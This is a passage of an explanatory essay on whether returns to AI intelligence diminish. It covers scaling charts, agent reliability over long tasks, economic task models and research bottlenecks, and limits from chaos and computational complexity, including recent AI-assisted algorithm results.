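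Scores on tests of reasoning show a similar pattern. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line as computing power increased. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the computing power used. Over a wider range, such charts usually show an S-curve, because scores can't exceed 100%. A curve that flattens near the top may therefore reflect an easy test rather than a limit on the system.

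The answer also depends on how resources are measured, because the same increase in computing power can produce very different gains depending on where a developer uses it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that developers typically need 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times more when running the model.

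### From accuracy to longer tasks

Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, then it completes n steps with probability p^n. Its chance of success falls to one-half at

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|
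| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, makes the tasks it can complete ten times as long. The next tenfold increase takes a gain of only 0.09 points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

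The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it does not show that longer tasks require little extra computing power. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so tasks ten times as long require an error rate one-tenth as high. If error rates fell as slowly as the loss in the 2020 scaling law, this would take 10^20 times as much computing power. Whether returns to computing power diminish still depends on how quickly additional computing power reduces errors.

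Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in the first group tested, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the gains did not seem to diminish with size. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since they tested at most four sizes of any one model family.

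They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among models from 2025 that reason at length before answering, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If errors are independent, those results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per addition, so a test of single additions would hardly have distinguished the two models.

The length of tasks that AI can finish also suggests much better returns than the loss figures imply. Using METR's data, Tadepalli estimates that extra computing power alone has lengthened these tasks about 2.8-fold a year. If computing power grew fourfold a year, the rate Forethought reports, task length rose roughly in proportion to C^0.75, where C is computing power. Returns on this measure still diminish, but doubling task length takes about 2.5 times the computing power, rather than a million times.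 The calculation is rough because developers changed how they used computing power as well as how much they used.

### When errors come in clusters

In the running-total experiment, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of constant accuracy. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues put false answers into the models' records of earlier turns. The more errors a model's record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors. Errors in the record did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering, perhaps because they worked out each new answer without referring back to old ones.

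Errors also cluster in practical work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may arise because hard parts of a task produce several errors in a row, whether or not one causes the next.

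When errors cluster, long runs without error can be more likely than the simple formula predicts. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps are wrong on average over many steps. Independent errors at that rate would give a 37% chance of 20 correct steps in a row. But an agent that starts well has only a 3% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, so its chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 54%.

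Success also depends on whether an agent repairs its mistakes. Suppose an unnoticed error has a 5% chance at each step of ruining the task. If the agent also has a 5% chance at each step of finding and repairing it, half of all errors ruin the task. If the chance of repair is 45%, only one in ten does. The agent can then complete much longer tasks without becoming more accurate at any step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this kind and finds that long-run success depends mainly on how often agents detect and repair their errors.

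These complications make it hard to convert one measure of task length into another. Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of a task, but withdrew the claim in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis showed that the rate falls. A falling rate is compatible with clustered errors, since agents that misunderstand a task may fail early, leaving mostly agents that go on to succeed.

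If an agent has an even chance of finishing a ten-hour task, a constant failure rate would give it a 99% chance on tasks of about nine minutes. The falling rate that Ord now finds more plausible would reduce that length to about half a minute. METR's statistical curve fits the data about as well and can give a length 20 times that of the falling-rate model. An agent's record on ten-hour tasks is therefore a very uncertain guide to the length of task it can finish with 99% reliability.

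### From completed tasks to economic value

A simple way to value longer tasks is by human wages, so that a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. Ben West, a commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), calls this an implausible simplification and asks for evidence on how value changes with capability. Longer tasks could be worth more than the human wages for them, because nobody has to divide the work and check each part, or less if mistakes are expensive and hard to find.

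Experiments provide some direct evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without help. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the translators' earnings per minute by 16.1%. If that relationship continued, doubling their earnings per minute would take about 44,000 times the computing power. In a second experiment, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali (2025) found that each year of progress in the models cut task time by 8%. Increases in computing power accounted for 56% of the gain.

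These are strongly diminishing returns, measured in money and time instead of test scores. But both experiments measured how much a model helps a person with a given task, so they could not show the value of AI that does the whole job. The gains in the second experiment were smaller for tasks that required models to use tools, which models have since become much better at.

OpenAI's accounts seem to show the opposite. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its computing power grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 and its annualised revenue tenfold. Friar presents this as a cycle in which more computing power leads to better models and more revenue. Ord doubts that computing power caused the revenue to grow in proportion, and suggests that revenue may instead have determined how much computing power OpenAI could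 afford.

OpenAI also uses much of its computing power to serve customers. A company that doubles its chips and its customers can double its revenue without making its model any more intelligent. The match between the growth rates of OpenAI's computing power and revenue is therefore very weak evidence about the value of greater intelligence.

### Altman's two claims

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals "the log of the resources used to train and run it" and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

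The two claims together imply something that people can test without a unit of intelligence. Write R for resources, I for intelligence and V for value. If I = ln(R) and value grows exponentially with intelligence, then

V = e^(k × I) = R^k

Returns to resources diminish if k is below one and increase if it is above one. "Super-exponential" means faster than Rᵏ for every k, so value would eventually outgrow every power of resources, including R² and R¹⁰.

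Altman's first claim has good support if intelligence means test scores in the middle of their range, where many scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power. His second claim has very little support. Merali's result for translators corresponds to a k of about 0.06, and even OpenAI's revenue figures, taken at face value, give a k of only about 1.

Investment can still be worthwhile when k is below one. Suppose spending $1 billion on AI brings benefits of $10 billion, and every tenfold increase in spending triples the benefits, so k is about 0.48. Raising spending to $10 billion costs $9 billion more and brings another $20 billion. The next tenfold increase costs $90 billion more and brings only another $60 billion, so the investor should stop before then. Altman also reports that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which would make further investment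 worthwhile for longer. This argument is separate from the claim of increasing returns and has better support.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord asks which conclusions about an intelligence explosion depend on the chosen measure. Let A be one measure of capability and B its logarithm. If A doubles every year, B rises by the same amount every year, so the same progress is exponential on scale A and linear on scale B. Growth that is faster than exponential on scale A may also not be on scale B. For example, if A grows as e^(t²), B grows only as t².

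However, if A becomes infinite by a certain date, so does B, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If capability becomes infinite in finite time on one measure, it does so on every similar measure, so the earlier result about research cycles does not depend on which of them a forecaster uses.

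Some common measures are not similar in this sense. An agent's average time between failures can become infinite without anything impossible happening, because its reliability only has to reach 100%. METR's task length resembles time between failures. If that length became infinite, AI would complete the kinds of task in METR's tests without failing, but it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity. Another system could also do much harder tasks, or the same ones with far less computing power.

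The threshold of one for r is correct only when efficiency is measured as the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If a forecaster used the square of that number instead, an r of 0.8 would become 1.6, although the technology had not changed. But doubling the square provides only 1.41 times as many researchers, so the threshold for acceleration would rise to two.

Comparing how long progress takes doesn't require a unit of intelligence. If automation lets developers make a decade's worth of progress every year, as in the earlier example, that is true on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order.

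## Inputs that intelligence cannot replace

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) discussing the "marginal returns to intelligence" and asking what else limits progress when intelligence is very high. He names five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. Several of these are inputs in the economic sense, so the original law applies to them directly. If intelligence grows while laboratories, machines and human decisions do not, its marginal product eventually falls.

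Suppose each of a biology team's projects takes four months of thinking and then six months of growing cells.

| Speed of thinking | Months per project | Projects per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 20 |

The first doubling of the team's thinking speed adds three projects a decade, and the third adds little more than one. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, and it is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between thinking and growing cells. More incubators would let the team run several projects side by side, but the cells would still take six months to grow. Money can therefore relieve a shortage of equipment much more easily than it can shorten a delay.

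### Tasks that people still do

Economists study such limits with task models. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied one to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Output requires many different tasks, which are complements. Machines do a share a of them and people do the rest. If K machines and L workers are spread evenly over their tasks, then

output = (a^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−a)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

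For an economy with 100 workers and σ at 0.5, this gives:

| Machines | Share of tasks automated | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 200 |
| 1 million | 50% | 400 |
| 100 | 90% | 122 |
| 1 million | 90% | 9,920 |

If people still do half the tasks, ten thousand times as many machines only doubles output. Automating more tasks without adding machines would lower output, because the 100 machines would be spread over too many tasks. Doing both raises output about 50-fold, since machines are plentiful and the 100 people can concentrate on a tenth of the tasks.

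With unlimited machines, output reaches a ceiling of the same form as Tadepalli's limit on research output. The ceiling disappears only when machines can do everything. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe the 2019 model as emphasising bottlenecks but allowing explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones calls the scarce tasks weak links. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had become brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers would not have made up for their failure.

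### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used a more detailed task model to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch brings no immediate gain because both cost the same at that moment, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business from 1950 to 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The share of tasks performed by machines rose from about a third to 81% over that period. If firms had kept improving their machines but automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Improving machines at the same tasks brought diminishing returns, and growth continued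 because firms automated new tasks.

The weakest part of this evidence is the measure of automation, which the two economists call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the guaranteed advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

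Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most studies find that capital and labour are complements, and recent estimates of the elasticity between them range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

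Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheaper. This is good evidence that computing and other inputs have been complements, but it doesn't distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

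### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. Let s be the share of total spending that now goes to those tasks. Only the remaining share, 1−s, then limits output:

output after / output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
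| Software (2% of output) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1% at their preferred σ and 2% at a σ of 0.5. The one-third for cognitive work is half of labour's two-thirds share of income. Infinite productivity there raises output by 50% when σ is 0.5, but by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. (Jones and Tonetti give 18% for that case, but the formula gives 19%.)

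The formula assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing to the other tasks. If they all moved to those tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the labour available for those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3 and no extra machines, output would then rise by 48%, not 19%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a lawyer would need time to become a good electrician, but 19% is a low estimate of the long-run gain.

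A later version of the calculation assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that replacing all of it would raise output by 19%. At a σ of 0.3 the gain would be 35%, so a 19% gain implies a σ of about 0.2.

Even if weak links limit the total gain from AI, that gain can arrive fast enough to cause a sudden upheaval. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5 and consider three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

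### Two forecasts

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. They run the simulation at two speeds.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

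In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Some limit would prevent this, as with other infinities in growth models.

The results are sensitive to changes in the model. In Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the faster case reaches 13.0%, compared with 9.6% in the March version. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the later version uses a σ of 0.2. A lower σ should by itself slow growth, so other changes must have more than offset that effect.

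### Intelligence and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy by whether work needs a physical presence. The intelligence sector covers all work that people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, however much thought they require. AI can easily replace people in the intelligence sector, but the outputs of the two sectors are complements.

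In education, for example, AI could keep improving lesson materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them, and many pupils learn less without a classroom. Kording and Marinescu use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that, with a fixed amount of physical work, output approaches a ceiling however much intelligence grows.

Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. This adds little to their argument, because differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the increases at issue. Information technology is a more relevant example. Its costs collapsed while its contribution to growth stayed moderate.

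Automation has a mixed effect on wages in their model because it raises total output but also pushes workers into physical jobs, where they compete with one another. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off sometime after AI has taken over the intelligence sector. More physical capital would raise wages by giving the people who move into physical jobs more to work with.

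### Bottlenecks in research

The same reasoning applies to research, which needs instruments, materials and buildings as well as thought. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. However intelligent the machines become, the pace of progress cannot rise by more than a factor of

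(1 / share of today's spending on tasks that remain limited)^(1/(1−σ))

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States goes to labour. If all the tasks that machines already do became infinitely productive, the tasks that people do would still limit progress. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But many of the machine tasks are done by microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which AI cannot replace. If AI made only half of the machine tasks infinitely productive, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

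The limit rises steeply when AI also takes over work that people now do. The table assumes infinite productivity on every task that people do not do:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 |

The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula because the laboratory can move money to whatever still limits its progress. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. With σ at 0.5, for example, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely good at the tasks it does.

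These figures describe the initial pace, and the lasting gain is smaller if ideas get harder to find. Even so, a modest acceleration adds up over time. If growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of about 15.

The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that team members of different ability were complements in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. But intelligence may substitute for laboratory instruments more or less easily than colleagues substitute for one another.

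Past improvements in instruments offer indirect evidence. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. As Charles Jones points out, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem in biology but has not by itself made drug development much faster. These cases are strong evidence that a huge gain on one task is not enough to produce a similar gain across a whole field, but they are weaker evidence about AI that can also choose the hypothesis.

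Benjamin Jones expects that very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly in particle physics or drug development.

He adds that the economy has a second layer of bottlenecks because it needs the products of many fields. Rapid progress in some fields would raise total output much less if the others did not advance.

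### Computing for experiments

AI research requires computing power as well as thought, because researchers test their ideas by training models. If a developer's computing power is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Tadepalli, whose model omits this problem, accepts that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour.

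Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much depends on σ between computing power and research labour. Their conditions for a software intelligence explosion, in the terms of the idea production function, are:

| σ between computing and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | labour's weight in research × λ > β |
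| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The top row is the familiar condition that r exceeds one. In the bottom row, the fixed stock of computing limits research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. In that case even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But if σ is only slightly below one, the limit is high, and AI labour could greatly speed up research before reaching it.

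One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing and labor are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above one.

But experiments may need more computing as the models grow. Suppose a developer's research chips can carry out ten full-size training runs of its newest model. If the next model takes ten times as much computing, the same chips can carry out only one. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and for the new model by the same proportion.

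Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what the companies used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the estimate near zero is particularly unreliable. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data but doesn't account for the growing amount of computing that each experiment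 needs.

### How long bottlenecks last

Weak links limit growth only until machines take them over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as labour's share of income stays steady, automation adds this much to annual growth in output per person:

rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks / (1 − σ)

| Annual fall in the share of tasks done by people | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
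| 1.7% (US average since 1950) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 20% |

Over this range, the pace of automation matters more than σ. At all of these elasticities, growth remains ordinary if that pace stays near its historical average and becomes extraordinary if AI automates the remaining tasks six times as fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found explosive growth in a model with bottlenecks because automation removed the weak links quickly enough.

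Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The blog Bayesian Investor instead predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs are needed for economic growth, and that annual growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. This prediction depends on AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks carrying over to physical ones. Recent advances in robots' dexterity make that possible, but they are much weaker evidence of rapid progress than AI's record on software.

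People can also make more robots and chips. Like Marshall's manufacturer, who buys a fourth planing machine, a developer short of experimental computing can buy more chips, and the returns to its researchers recover. Today's equipment is therefore not a permanent limit. But factories and power stations take years to build, so this argument gives less support to predictions of an explosion within months. Even Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

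Researchers may also find ways to need less of the scarce input. A team with good judgement can run fewer and smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, people's ability to extrapolate from small experiments stays fixed. An AI that kept getting better at this would weaken the bottleneck. Kording and Marinescu note that σ between their two sectors would rise if technology turned physical tasks into virtual ones, for example by replacing crash tests with reliable computer simulations.

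In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) adds that companies have strong reasons to aim innovation at bottlenecks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number can grow with investment. Calibrating a model on the last 40 years or more leaves out what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years. Coey also doubts that the way research produces ideas will stay the same.

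People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers offered in the early 1970s, yet American economic growth has stayed near 2% a year. A prediction in 1970 that such progress would transform growth would have been wrong. But those computers could do only a narrow range of tasks without human direction. Their history is therefore good evidence about what happens when a few tasks become almost free, but much weaker evidence about machines that can learn most tasks.

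New technology can also create more work for people. Discussing Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observed that people still perform a large share of the important research tasks in particle physics, even though computers took over vast amounts of calculation. Better detectors and faster analysis raise new questions about what to measure and how to interpret it. This pattern will end if AI can answer those questions too.

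Some tasks may stay with people by choice, because the law requires a human decision or customers want a human being. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation with 3% of tasks permanently reserved for people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. People could still be very rich by then. With σ at 0.3, cutting the share of tasks that people do from 19% in 2023 to 3% would raise the ceiling on output per person about 14-fold.

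## Limits set by the problems themselves

Given enough time, people can relieve most shortages of laboratories and chips. But on some tasks, extra thought might bring smaller and smaller gains even if every other input were plentiful. For example, if a delivery route is already within one per cent of the shortest possible, more planning can shorten it by at most one per cent.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, collected the arguments for this view in an essay that Asia Times republished in July 2026. By then, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim that had been open for 87 years, but daily life and productivity had changed little. Smith asks whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He quotes Chollet, who now compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Smith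 himself argues that intelligence extracts information from data, which contain a limited amount of it.

The unchanged economy is weak evidence for such limits, because slow adoption or a shortage of physical inputs would also have this effect. Testing the claim requires examining particular kinds of problem.

### Forecasts of chaotic systems

Smith's clearest example is chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a meteorologist's measurements are off by 1°C, the error in the forecast doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 8°C. Three doublings take six days. Halving the initial error leaves room for one more doubling, or two more days:

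useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

| Initial error | Useful range |
|---|---|
| 1°C | 6 days |
| 0.5°C | 8 days |
| 0.25°C | 10 days |
| 0.001°C | 26 days |

Instruments a thousand times as accurate add only 20 days to the range of a forecast. The formula sets no final limit on how far ahead we can forecast, but forecasting the weather on a particular day a century ahead would require an initial error smaller than 10^(−5,000) of a degree.

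There is a finite limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast if small errors double faster than large ones. If forecasts are useful for six days, and halving the measurement error adds two days, halving it again adds one day, a third halving adds half a day and so on, then all the halvings together add less than four days. No forecast is then useful beyond ten days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may behave like this, with a limit of a few weeks for the largest weather patterns. Genuine randomness would also set a limit that no measurement could remove.

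Better thinking can improve the meteorologist's model of the atmosphere, but it can't replace missing measurements. Chaos is also a much bigger obstacle to some tasks than to others. Anyone can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January ten years from now, even though nobody can predict the temperature on a given July afternoon. A pilot can keep an aircraft level without predicting every gust, by correcting for each one as it comes. Smith's argument from chaos is therefore strong for detailed, distant predictions and much weaker for predicting averages or controlling a system.

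### Searching every combination

A thief guessing a random key of n binary digits, who learns only whether each guess is right, can do no better than try the 2^n possible keys one by one. Doubling the computing power lets the thief search keys one digit longer in the same time. At a billion guesses a second, finding a 50-digit key takes up to 13 days and finding a 60-digit key takes up to 37 years. A thousand times as many computers would therefore add about ten digits.

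Intelligence does not help a thief guess the key, though an intelligent thief might look for a note with the key on it. Most practical problems also contain clues. The satisfiability problem, for instance, is to make n yes-or-no choices that meet a list of conditions, as in planning a timetable. According to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), nobody knows a method that solves the general problem in as few as 1.99999^n steps. Nobody has proved that no such method exists.

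A better method can matter far more than extra computing. The table gives the largest problem that about 10^15 (2^50) steps can solve:

| Steps the method needs | Largest n | Effect of doubling the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 50 | adds 1 |
| 1.5^n | 85 | adds 1.7 |
| 1.1^n | 363 | adds 7.3 |
| n³ | 104,000 | adds 26% |
| n² | 33.6 million | adds 41% |

An exhaustive search through 363 choices would take 2^313 times as much computing as an exhaustive search through 50. Someone who discovered a method that needs 1.1^n steps for n choices could solve the 363-choice problem with no more computing than the exhaustive search through 50 takes.

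### A barrier that fell

Two famous barriers of this kind fell in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, roughly one for each pair of numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced these times without lowering either exponent. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

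Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the central algorithm after an employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Working without human input, it produced 16 million tokens (pieces of text). The two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened the result.

The algorithm builds on earlier proofs that a fast way to find certain triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Researchers had taken these proofs as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, which, by the earlier proofs, also gave fast methods for the other two problems. The method multiplies two long, thin grids of numbers but computes only the entries it needs. It repeatedly splits the multiplication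 into smaller ones and skips any that contribute nothing to those entries.

The gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1.6% of the steps, and saving half of them would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. These figures assume that the old and new methods have the same constant factor in their running times. The new constants are "enormous", so the textbook methods remain the practical choice. Other researchers improved the exponents within the month. Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, reached 2.9964 for shortest paths with a simpler method. Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, reached 2.9945 for shortest paths and 1.9945 for 3SUM. The 3SUM exponent would save about 11% of the steps on a billion numbers.

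Sometimes a new method brings a much larger gain. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains a proof by OpenAI that lowered the exponent for multiplying two square grids of numbers from 2.371339 to 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, this would cut the number of steps to about a third, again ignoring constants. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that a broad family of refinements of the older approach could not lower the exponent below about 2.31. Their result still holds for that family, but OpenAI's proof used a different approach.

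### How few limits are proven

The proven minimum work for solving a problem by any method is usually far below what the best known methods need. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a new minimum of this kind for the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. Any formula for the permanent that uses only basic arithmetic must have a length of at least order n⁴ divided by a further factor. The best known formulas have a length of roughly 2^n. For n = 100, the proven minimum is at most about 10^8, while the best known formulas have a length of about 10^30.

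Researchers had proved that 3SUM requires n² steps, but only for methods that rely on testing combinations of three numbers. The new algorithm instead works with remainders after division by a prime number, so the proof does not cover it.

This history doesn't show that satisfiability is easy. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that 3SUM and shortest paths already had fast solutions in more powerful theoretical models of computing, while satisfiability has none. But experts' expectations aren't reliable either. The same paper left open the versions of 3SUM with four or more numbers, and suggested a reason for the lack of progress. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, used ChatGPT to beat the supposed limit for every version with an odd number of numbers.

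An approximate answer is also often good enough. A haulier choosing from 50 parcels to load a lorry as close as possible to its weight limit has 2^50 combinations to consider. Known methods can come within a fraction ε of the best load in about (1/ε)² steps, plus a small number to read the list, which is about 10,000 steps for ε = 1%. Returns still diminish, because halving the permitted error quadruples the work, but the haulier can stop long before the amount of work becomes a problem.

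### Tasks with a best possible score

A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of intelligence can beat perfect play. Gains also shrink as scores approach 100%. A student who scores 80% on a test and then halves the number of errors each year scores 90%, 95% and 97.5% over the next three years. The shrinking gains may only mean that the test is too easy, as may be the case with AI's scores on reasoning tests.

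Smith suggests that AI will surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but may never be much better than thoughtful people at deciding where to get lunch. This is plausible, because a diner can enjoy a lunch only so much. But the same limit need not apply to other tasks, and the mathematical results show how much room for improvement some of them had. Chollet's comparison with a ball needs evidence that most valuable tasks are near their limits before it can support a claim about intelligence in general.

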